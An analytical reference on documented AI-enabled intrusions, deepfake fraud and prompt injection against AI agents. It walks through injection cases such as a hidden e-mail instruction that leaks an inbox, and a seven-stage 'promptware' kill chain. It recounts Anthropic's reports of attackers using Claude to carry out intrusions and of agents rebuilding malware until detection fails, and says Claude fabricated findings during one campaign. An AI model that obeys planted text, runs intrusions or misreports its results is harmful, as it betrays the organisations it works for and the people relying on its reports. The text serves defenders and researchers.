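# Documented AI-enabled cyberattacks, deepfake fraud and prompt injection against deployed agents

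## The three kinds of attack and how they come to be recorded

AI-enabled attacks are crimes and acts of espionage in which an AI system does some of the attacker's work, supplies a false identity, or is itself the target. Three kinds now have a sizable public record: break-ins that AI systems largely carry out, frauds that use AI-generated faces and voices, and planted instructions that turn an AI system against its owner. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the hackers ran a break-in campaign with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about US$25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Russian-speaking extortionist slipped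 instructions into an AI company's automated testing environment, which then handed over the company's keys.

These cases became public in different ways. Google reconstructed the break-in from the attackers' code and from victim data on a server they had used. Arup and the Hong Kong police disclosed the company's transfer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caught the extortionist using them. How a case becomes public largely determines which parts of the attack anyone can know about.

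### Agents and break-ins

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as running code, reading mail, browsing and making payments, as well as answer questions. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but descriptions of an agent's parts agree fairly well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six security agencies in five countries, lists the model, external tools, external data, memory and a planning workflow, plus the permissions that let the agent access other systems.

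Software around the model, known as the harness, gives it a goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

The harm a misdirected agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. The six agencies give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a firm's finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in that agent's workflow gains all the agent's access and can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did the work. The agencies therefore insist on least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

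An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder does there afterwards. It usually follows the same stages. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, finding out which machines and services a target exposes. They then get in through a software flaw or with a stolen credential. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a key, or an access token or API key that lets software act on an account without anyone typing a password. Once inside, the attackers spread to other machines, often using more credentials they find along the way, then collect the data they want and take it out.

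AI can enter this sequence in two ways. One is to assist a person who runs the intrusion and asks a model for help with single steps. Until recently, nearly all the uses that Google's investigators described were of this kind, such as writing deceptive emails, writing code and summarising stolen documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May 2026 that attackers still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

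The AI can also orchestrate the attack, choosing the steps and chaining them together. Software built for this is called an agentic offensive framework. It lets agents find and exploit weaknesses in a target with little or no human direction, and some of these frameworks are free to download.

AI can orchestrate an attack to different degrees, which is one reason more than one case can be called the "first". In GTG-1002, the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people picked the targets and approved each move to the next stage, while the model did most of the work in between. (GTG labels are Anthropic's names for threat actors, the people or groups behind an attack.) Google's claim a year later goes further, since nobody approved anything while the attack ran. "Fully automated" refers only to the running of that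 attack. People had still built the system, and its configuration file contained instructions in Russian for the user on where to enter API keys.

### Imitated faces and voices

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that passes for a real person. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as material that is plausible enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and that AI materially helped to make. This definition includes face swaps but not colour correction.

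*Deep Fakes*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), covers the main deepfake methods. For a face swap, a neural network learns to reduce a picture of a face to a compact code for expression, lighting and direction of gaze, and to build a different person's face with the same expression from that code. When the impostor moves and talks, the viewer sees the target doing so. Face reenactment starts from footage of the target. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the target's face, and the impostor's video controls the model's expressions and lip movements.

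Voice cloning, which generates speech in a particular person's voice, also has two common forms. Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech in the target's voice, and voice conversion makes the impostor's speech sound like the target's while keeping the words.

All of these need recordings of the target. The German office said a face swap needs a few minutes of good, varied video. It said cloning a voice takes several hours of audio, or a few minutes if the system has already learned from many other speakers, and that research methods need only seconds but produce lower quality. Its guide still refers to the European Union's AI law as a draft, so these figures are some years old and probably too high now, as the office expected them to fall. For its own demonstration, it cloned its president's voice from about ten minutes of mediocre audio taken from public videos, so an executive's published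 interviews can give an impostor enough material.

Live imitation is harder than the edited kind because the forger can't correct errors afterwards. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that the fakes generated for real-time use in the study were lower in quality than fakes finished in post-processing. That gap may well have narrowed since. It matters less for fraud, where the fake has to convince someone on a compressed video call who has no particular reason to doubt it. In what the German office calls "CEO fraud", an employee hears an imitation of the chief executive's voice on the telephone and makes the payment. The employee accepts the voice as proof of identity, so in practice a familiar voice or face serves as a credential, as a password does.

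### Why a planted sentence can work as an order

Prompt injection is text that an AI system treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it into something the system will read later, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code file, and needs no access to the system. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions. The recipient's e-mail agent reads the message, gathers sensitive correspondence from the inbox and forwards it to the attacker.

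Even capable models fall for prompt injection because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model only predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older and similar-looking problem in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. A language model has no separate channel for data. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application, the line reaches the model in the same form as the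 recruiter's own request.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or clearly mark outside text. These measures make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully fix the problem as they did SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority.

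His pessimism is about the model, but the software around the model can still block an action. The e-mail attack needs an agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send messages out, a combination practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, the agent cannot leak the inbox this way, even if the model follows the e-mail's instructions.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

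Break-ins by AI agents and deepfake frauds use AI as a tool, while prompt injection targets AI itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group groups its findings the same way, and the Frontier Model Forum also treats the security of agents separately from their use by criminals. The separation is sensible for defence, because the developer has to act when an attacker uses its model, while the organisation that deployed an agent has to act when the agent is the target.

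Some incidents fit more than one category. The six agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider, drawing on its legitimate access to steal data or switch off defences while it appears to function normally. The extortionist mentioned at the beginning, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020, used a planted instruction to obtain credentials from the testing environment, including API keys for several providers' AI models. The attacker then switched to those keys for further AI-assisted intrusion attempts against the same company and unrelated ones, at someone else's expense. Anyone counting incidents could fairly record this one as prompt injection, an AI-enabled cyberattack, or both.

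### Who keeps the records

Nobody sees a whole attack, but AI developers have the closest view of how the AI was used, because their account logs record the attacker's prompts, the model's responses, the tools it called and the speed of the activity. Only developers can say with any precision how the work was divided between person and machine. But their logs cover only their own services. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it can see only the use of Claude, so it misses whatever an attacker does with a rival's model or with one running on private hardware. When attackers use stolen API keys, their activity is also logged under the names of the keys' rightful owners.

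A log is partly the model's own account of events, and that account can be wrong. During GTG-1002, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that did not work. A model's report of a successful theft is therefore weak evidence that one occurred until someone has checked with the victim.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found and says they are not typical misuse, so they cannot be used to estimate rates. Admitting that criminals used its product is awkward for the company, but a detailed account of catching them advertises its vigilance. Anthropic also used the GTG-1002 report to recommend AI for defence.

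Incident responders, the specialists who investigate a breach, work from the traces left on machines. They can establish how the intruder got in and what went missing, but they mostly have to infer the role of AI. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group expressed high confidence that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers know about before its maker has a fix. It had no model logs and did not think that its own model, Gemini, was involved. It relied on the style of the script, which had tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Style is a reasonable basis for inferring how someone wrote the script, but it is little help in establishing who or what directed the attack. It will also become weaker evidence as more programmers write all their code with AI.

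Responders' data are a biased sample because they see only attacks on their clients and their own networks. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* warns that its data are a subset of observed activity and may not represent all customers. Otto noted that the automated tools Google found favor speed over stealth and leave noisy traces, so quieter attackers are probably under-represented. Many responders also sell protection. The web page with Google's May findings invites readers to request a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service, which is some reason to be cautious about how the findings are worded, though not to disbelieve them.

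Police and court records are the main source on deepfake fraud, but they depend on complaints. They are reliable about money, since bank transfers leave a record and courts can compel and test evidence. They are less reliable about the technology. Unless someone recorded the call, investigators have no face or voice to examine and must rely on what the victim remembers. Some victims would rather say nothing, and a firm that has paid out may find it less embarrassing to blame a sophisticated deepfake than to admit that its payment procedure was lax.

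Government cybersecurity agencies also work largely from what victims tell them. In November 2026 Switzerland's agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, all by unknown attackers, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the attacks targeted critical infrastructure operators. The victims also included small and medium-sized companies, which came forward voluntarily. In an advisory that Tuesday, the agency reported that the agents had succeeded in every case known so far, but two days later its director said they had succeeded in four out of five. The agency did not explain the change, though a failed fifth attack reported between the two statements would account for it. With only five cases, a different outcome in one changes the success rate by twenty percentage points.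 An agency whose job is to warn people also has good reason to publish before it has all the facts.

Researchers avoid most of these problems by staging the attack themselves. They know exactly what they did, can repeat it, and can report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system do what the attacker wanted. Case reports cannot provide that rate because failed attempts mostly go unnoticed. But a test shows only what is possible under conditions the researcher chose, not whether criminals attempt it. Rates from different tests are also hard to compare because many questions of agent security still lack standard benchmarks, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Incentives can also affect which results are reported, since a striking success is easier to publish than a string of failures, while a company testing its own product would prefer the attacks to fail.

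Two of these records sometimes cover the same events. They can be matched because developers and responders publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or files, that help others recognise the same attacker. One of the espionage operations in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, and Microsoft's investigators had already described the same method of theft in July of that year. Such agreement is good evidence that the intrusions took place. The evidence for Claude's role in them is still Anthropic's logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

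## How the attacks are classified

Organisations that investigate the same break-in can compare findings only if they use the same terms. Several public schemes supply such terms. Some classify the attacker's behaviour, while others classify the weakness in the software or the harm to the victim. The schemes are much worse at recording how much of an attack an AI system ran on its own.

### The main schemes

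MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a free catalogue that is the standard scheme for classifying intrusions. It consists of tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, getting credentials is a tactic, and searching files for passwords is a technique for doing so. Each technique has an identifier, and entries for known groups and campaigns list the techniques each one used. MITRE (2026) bases ATT&CK on real attacks and intends it as a common language for defenders. A company can use the catalogue to check which techniques its monitoring would detect.

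MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK version 20 that covers ordinary business networks. *Updates* (2026) for April reports that version 19 split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two. The Russian security firm Positive Technologies explains in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that the split is based on the attacker's intent. "Stealth" now covers blending into normal activity, and "Defense Impairment" covers switching off or damaging security tools. Figures for defence evasion from before April 2026 therefore have no exact equivalent in later data.

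ATT&CK has mostly treated AI as something attackers use. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems themselves. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, and MITRE links the entries for tactics the two share, such as reconnaissance. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, dates the first 14 techniques for attacking agents to October 2025, when MITRE worked with the agent-security firm Zenity. The new entries in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include taking credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through the agent's own tools. ATLAS also has a category of prompt injection besides the direct and indirect forms. MITRE's *Triggered* describes it as planted text that takes effect only when a user's action or some other event sets it off.

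ATLAS includes techniques whether or not criminals have tried them. MITRE labels a technique "feasible" if researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" if testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), MITRE's joint research programme with industry, has prepared test scenarios that let defenders rehearse attacks, including prompt injection against company chatbots.

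OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, classifies weaknesses in applications and publishes Top 10 lists to help developers decide what to fix first. Prompt injection was number one on both the 2023 and 2025 lists for language-model applications, according to the cross-reference page *prompt injection* from the certification body HITRUST. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications. It begins with goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and also includes misuse of the agent's tools and permissions. The rankings reflect the contributors' judgement of what matters most, so they don't show how often criminals succeed with prompt injection.

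The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. It is mainly a vocabulary for researchers and standards writers. According to Vectra AI, its broad categories are evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Evasion attacks alter an input so that the model misjudges it, and poisoning attacks corrupt the data the model learns from. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Abuse attacks turn a working system to the attacker's purposes, for instance through planted content. NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows about the model and what they can control. This works better for laboratory tests, where researchers set these conditions in advance, than for crimes, where usually only the attacker knows them.

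### Prompt injection as malware

The term "prompt injection" covers both a prank on a chatbot and the theft of a whole inbox. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term has become too broad and proposes "promptware" for prompts that work like malware. A kill chain is the ordered series of stages in an attack. The paper rejects the comparison with SQL injection, as David C does, but its reason is how far the damage can spread. SQL injection usually affects one database, while a planted prompt can use whatever permissions and tools the application has.

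Promptware has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the model sets aside its safety limits, which practitioners call jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt makes the system reveal what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions remain in the system's memory or stored documents.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends further orders.
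6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for, such as data or a payment.

Attackers in an ordinary intrusion scout the target before they enter, but in a prompt injection attack they can use the planted prompt to gather information only after it is inside the system.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents involving AI products in use. They found that at least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages, although their introduction puts the number at 15. Early attacks involved three stages and recent ones five. The review is good evidence that long attacks are possible against real products, but weaker evidence of a trend in crime, because the 36 include researchers' demonstrations.

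Many harmful injections don't need all seven stages. The line hidden in a CV for the recruiter's model, for example, needs only the first and the last. Approving applications is part of the model's job, so there is no safety limit to overcome. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". It is useful mostly for defence, because each later stage gives developers another chance to stop the attack, for example by limiting what an agent stores in memory or whom it can write to.

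### One campaign under several schemes

The espionage campaign GTG-1002, which Claude mostly carried out, has its own ATT&CK entry, C0062. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for it, from scanning the targets' networks to extracting data. Defenders can learn from the list, for example, that the attackers got in through a flaw in internet-facing software and then used stolen credentials, both familiar problems with known remedies.

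The identifiers record very little about Claude's role. One covers obtaining AI, in this case access to the coding agent Claude Code, but it would apply equally to someone who used a chatbot to polish one e-mail. Another, "Automated Collection", comes closer to describing what Claude did, and MITRE comments beside it that Claude gathered data without human direction. But the same technique also covers an ordinary script that copies files every night. The phrase "minimal human involvement" appears only in the summary at the top. Without the summary and comments, the entry could almost describe a team of people using the same hacking tools.

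Anthropic's own mapping of the campaign, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counts 30 techniques and names three that are missing from MITRE's list, including one for using remote-access services to move between machines. MITRE lists no technique for spreading inside a network, even though its summary mentions that the attackers did so. The count depends partly on who does the mapping, probably because Guru and colleagues had the company's logs while MITRE worked from published reports.

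Under ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, the attacked system is Claude itself, because the attackers got around its safeguards and misused it. Neither covers the break-ins at about 30 organisations. OWASP's AI lists hardly apply, since the attackers got in through a flaw in ordinary software. Promptware is also a poor fit, because the attackers used Claude directly and didn't need to plant anything in someone else's application.

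The OECD's monitor classifies events by harm, separating AI incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), records the theft of 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data with the help of Claude and ChatGPT. The entry makes the loss clear to policymakers but contains almost nothing to help defenders stop the next attack. The monitor also labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is better used to find other sources than as evidence.

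### The gap in ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues see the missing information about GTG-1002 as a general fault in ATT&CK. They mapped a year of malicious activity on 832 banned Claude accounts to ATT&CK, and every action they recorded fitted an existing category. But ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system chaining the stages of an attack on its own, deciding mid-attack to change course, or acting without human intervention. GTG-1002 received Anthropic's maximum risk score, though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors.

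That comparison is partly circular. The score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so a heavily automated campaign is bound to score high. The gap is still real, as MITRE's entry for the campaign shows.

It is less obvious whether ATT&CK should fill this gap. The catalogue exists to help defenders recognise behaviour, and a search through a list of accounts may look much the same whether a person or an agent runs it. Without model logs, investigators would also often have to guess which identifier applied. However, agents may be recognisable by the way they work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns, tracked for the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. If such traces prove reliable, an identifier for orchestration would help defenders find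 these attacks, not only label them afterwards.

MITRE has since changed ATT&CK, and had begun doing so before Anthropic published. Guru and colleagues used version 18, although version 19 had come out five weeks before their analysis. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that version 19 added techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content. These techniques describe an attacker's preparations but do not address who runs the attack.

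Guru and colleagues also reported that Anthropic was talking to MITRE about further changes. ATT&CK version 20, released in October 2026, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for the Mexican breach. According to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, the additions include prompt injection and taking data out through AI agents, so ATT&CK now overlaps more with ATLAS. It is unclear whether the gap has closed, because MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention an identifier for autonomous chaining or for an AI's decision to change course.

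### A scale of human involvement

Companies use "autonomous" and "fully automated" for quite different degrees of human control, so neither term works well as an identifier. This reference uses its own unofficial scale, shown below. It classifies attacks by who carries out the steps of an intrusion, who chooses the next step, and whether the attack ever waits for a person's approval.

| Level | What people do during the intrusion | What the AI does | Example |
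|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Carry out the steps themselves | Helps with single steps, such as writing an e-mail or correcting code | Most of the uses Google's investigators described up to May 2026 |
| Directed | Set each task and choose the next | Carries out the task with its tools | An operator has an agent search one server, reads the result and then sets another task |
| Supervised | Choose the target and approve or correct the work at certain points | Chooses and chains the steps between those points | GTG-1002 |
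| Unattended | Nothing that the attack depends on | Chooses and carries out all the steps | The campaign by Russian-speaking hackers, as Google's analysts understand it |

Orchestration begins at the supervised level. "Unattended", like "fully automated", describes only how an intrusion is run, and people may still have chosen the target. The scale does not measure danger, because a skilled criminal with an AI assistant can steal far more than an unattended agent that cannot get past a login page.

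A campaign can be at different levels at different stages, for example if an agent working unattended finds a way in and a person then takes over. A single label for that whole campaign would be misleading.

Whether an attack was supervised or unattended is the hardest distinction to draw from evidence, because an approval typed on the attacker's computer doesn't appear on the victim's. If hundreds of actions follow one another within seconds, nobody approved them one by one, but someone could still have approved the stage as a whole.

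### How deepfake fraud disappears into other categories

One can classify a deepfake fraud by its medium (such as a cloned voice or a live video call), its target (an employee with access to the company's accounts, a private person, or a bank's automated identity check), or the crime (such as payment fraud or extortion). The medium matters most to people who build detectors, and the target to people who design payment procedures.

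ATT&CK classifies such a fraud under several entries. In the Arup case, making the false colleagues would come under generating audio-visual content, the video call under impersonation, and the transfer under financial theft. Even the entry for audio-visual content doesn't establish that AI was involved, because it also covers material that people produce by hand with editing tools, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog.

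Police mostly classify attacks by crime, because fraud law generally punishes deceiving someone out of money, whatever the means. A prosecutor has to prove the deception and the loss, but not which software produced the voice. Cloning a chief executive's voice to commit fraud is therefore the same offence as mimicking it unaided, and both are counted in the same statistic. The FBI's complaint categories also mainly name the type of fraud. As a result, a case like Arup's can be counted among thousands of payment frauds that involved only a forged e-mail.

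Police can count deepfakes only if they separately flag complaints that involve AI. That flag depends largely on the victim realising that the face or voice was synthetic, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted.

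## Intrusions reported by AI developers

Much of what the public knows about how attackers divide work between people and AI comes from one company, Anthropic. The four main cases it has reported date from mid-2025 to August 2026. In that time, attackers handed more of the work to AI and Anthropic published more information that outsiders could check, though both changes were less steady than headlines suggest.

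### GTG-2002: extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic identified the operation in June 2025 and reported it in August. It counted at least 17 organisations "potentially" affected within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

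The attacker used Claude at every stage. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for vulnerable ones, looked for important servers inside the networks and collected credentials. When security software caught the attacker's tools, Claude helped disguise them. It then sorted the stolen records, which included bank details, patient information and export-controlled defence documents. Finally, it analysed each victim's finances, proposed a ransom and wrote the note. Demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic's summary of the case mentions some above that range.

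The attacker gave Claude standing instructions about preferred methods. Within them, according to Anthropic, Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Anthropic's statements differ on how independent Claude was. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, contrasting the case with GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Either statement alone is misleading, but both can be true, because a model can carry out every step while a person keeps choosing the next one. This is the "directed" level on this reference's scale.

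Data theft is the only confirmed damage, and Anthropic is the only source for it. The company named no victims and reported no payments, so nobody can estimate the loss. The ransom notes it published are simulations and only illustrate what the attacker sent. It did not attribute the crime to a particular person or country. The only clue is a reconstructed instruction file in which the attacker asks Claude to communicate in Russian, which is weak evidence of the attacker's identity or location.

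### GTG-1002: espionage against about 30 organisations

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days while banning the accounts it identified, and published its report on 13 November. The attackers targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the roughly 30 attempted break-ins succeeded.

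The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. It split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which worked in parallel using ordinary security-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the tools were open source, and the attackers' own code mainly connected them to the model. As in GTG-2002, the attackers hid their purpose from the model.

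Anthropic gives this division of labour:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services, for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Entry | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
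| Spreading inside | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of the credentials and access to especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Little or nothing |
| Taking data out | Summarised what it had found | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack so that it could resume after a break | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

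According to a summary Anthropic published the same day, people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They made these decisions quickly. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

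The best-known figure from the case is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, which excludes strategy such as choosing targets, while its summary applies it to the whole campaign. Neither defines the unit. It probably isn't working time, because at the midpoints of the two examples people account for only 4 or 5% of the hours, rather than 10 to 20%. Anthropic derived the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it is better read as "most of the work" than as a measurement.

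It is also unclear how much of the chaining Claude did. Anthropic calls Claude an orchestration system, but also writes that the framework's "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from stage to stage. If an ordinary program decided when each stage ended, Claude chose the steps within stages but not the overall order. That would still be far more than helping a person with single steps, but the campaign would be a less clear example of AI orchestration than the title of Anthropic's report suggests.

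Claude also offered credentials that did not work and announced important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The attackers therefore had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Much of that checking could have happened outside Claude, where Anthropic can't see it, so people may well have done more than 10 to 20% of the work.

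Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publication. It had originally written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, "often multiple per second". The original rate was too high by a factor of roughly a thousand, and Anthropic had used it to argue that no human team could have kept up. That argument still holds, because nobody can type several requests a second for long, but this rate is ordinary for software. The speed is good evidence that nobody wrote the requests one by one, but it doesn't show how good Claude's decisions were.

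Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but gave no reasons. The choice of targets fits espionage, and handing access to other teams suggests a sizeable organisation, but neither is specific to China. In September 2026 Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This is a weaker claim, though it may only be looser wording, and the company has not explained the difference.

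### The objections to the GTG-1002 report

An outsider cannot verify any of this from the report. Its 13 pages contain no indicators of compromise. Anthropic named no victim, and it cited no agency, security firm or affected organisation that had confirmed the account.

Some of this has innocent explanations. Organisations that have lost secrets to spies seldom want publicity, and Anthropic did notify the authorities and some of those affected. The attackers used common tools, so traces of those tools would have been of limited use. But the addresses of the attackers' servers would have been useful, and security companies publish those even for state-backed groups. The omission is a fault in the report and a reason to call the account unverified, but only a weak reason to think it false.

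Anthropic was also describing its own product. It wrote that AI agents could now do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", which is alarming but also flattering to a company that sells them. But it admitted that its safeguards had failed to prevent the attack, that few of the break-ins succeeded and that Claude made things up. A company inventing a story to promote its product would have left most of that out. Anthropic is more likely to have distorted the account through emphasis, with phrases such as "fundamental shift" and the prominence it gave to a percentage that nobody can recalculate.

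A less obvious weakness is that Anthropic's investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the attack. Analysts need help of this kind with logs that large. But Claude had overstated its findings to the attackers, and Anthropic does not explain how its investigators made sure that Claude wasn't also overstating its findings to them.

These objections weaken some parts of the account more than others. It is hard to doubt that someone used Claude to attack these organisations, because Anthropic had the logs and little reason to invent something so embarrassing. But the number of real breaches, the division of labour and the role of the Chinese state all depend on judgements that only Anthropic has been able to make.

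Every technique listed in MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* cites a single source, Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation. It restates the company's account in standard terms and would look the same if the account were wrong. At most, it shows that MITRE's staff found the report credible enough to catalogue. They were slightly more cautious than Anthropic about the culprit, whom they describe as having a "likely China nexus".

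In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several newer groups but none for GTG-1002, so the original objection still applies to that case.

### GTG-20006: Russian-aligned espionage

GTG-20006, one of the newer groups with published indicators, spied mainly on Ukraine and its European supporters. Its operation was among those that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, including ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms manufacturers. The group was particularly interested in military drones.

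"More than 20" is therefore a count of targets, not all of which were victims. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* blurs this distinction by saying that the campaign hit more than 20 government and defence organisations.

Anthropic reports that the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent days taking apart. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

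The group used AI at every stage. Agents listed people to deceive, set up the websites and e-mails to deceive them, and watched for successes. During intrusions, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, gathered credentials and moved through networks under the operators' direction. Afterwards, it organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

The most novel part was how the group maintained its malware. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents altered and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but adds that attackers can outpace them "at least in theory". It does not report how often the rebuilding worked or how long it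 took.

In its account of the case, Anthropic describes the operators as mostly refining the instructions that guided the agents. Later in the same report, it gives the case as an example of a person making each targeting decision. Some jobs ran with nobody present, such as renewing stolen access tokens and emptying victims' cloud storage on a schedule. So on this reference's scale, the intrusions were mostly directed, and parts of the maintenance and collection were unattended.

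#### The overlap with Microsoft's findings

GTG-20006 is the best documented of the four cases because Microsoft had investigated some of the same activity. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) described CaptiveCrunch, a campaign against hotel Wi-Fi networks by a group it calls Storm-2945. Anthropic identifies the hotel method in GTG-20006 as the one Microsoft described. In both reports the attackers also tricked people into authorising access to their Microsoft 365 accounts and used malware that blocked updates to the victim's security software. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware posing as a "Cloud Sync Service".

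Microsoft published its own indicators, including web domains, server addresses and digital fingerprints of files. It also saw the attackers rapidly changing their main tool. This fits Anthropic's account of automatic rebuilding, although a hard-working programmer could also explain the pace.

Microsoft gives less evidence about the role of AI. It observed the group using AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Its most specific evidence is one script whose consistent style and thorough comments suggest that the script's author "might have" had AI help. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating in the investigation, so some of its information about the AI may come from Anthropic. If so, the two reports are not independent on that point. They are much closer to independent on the break-ins, because Microsoft could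 study those through the malware and the attackers' servers. The security firm ReliaQuest had also reported part of the campaign a week earlier.

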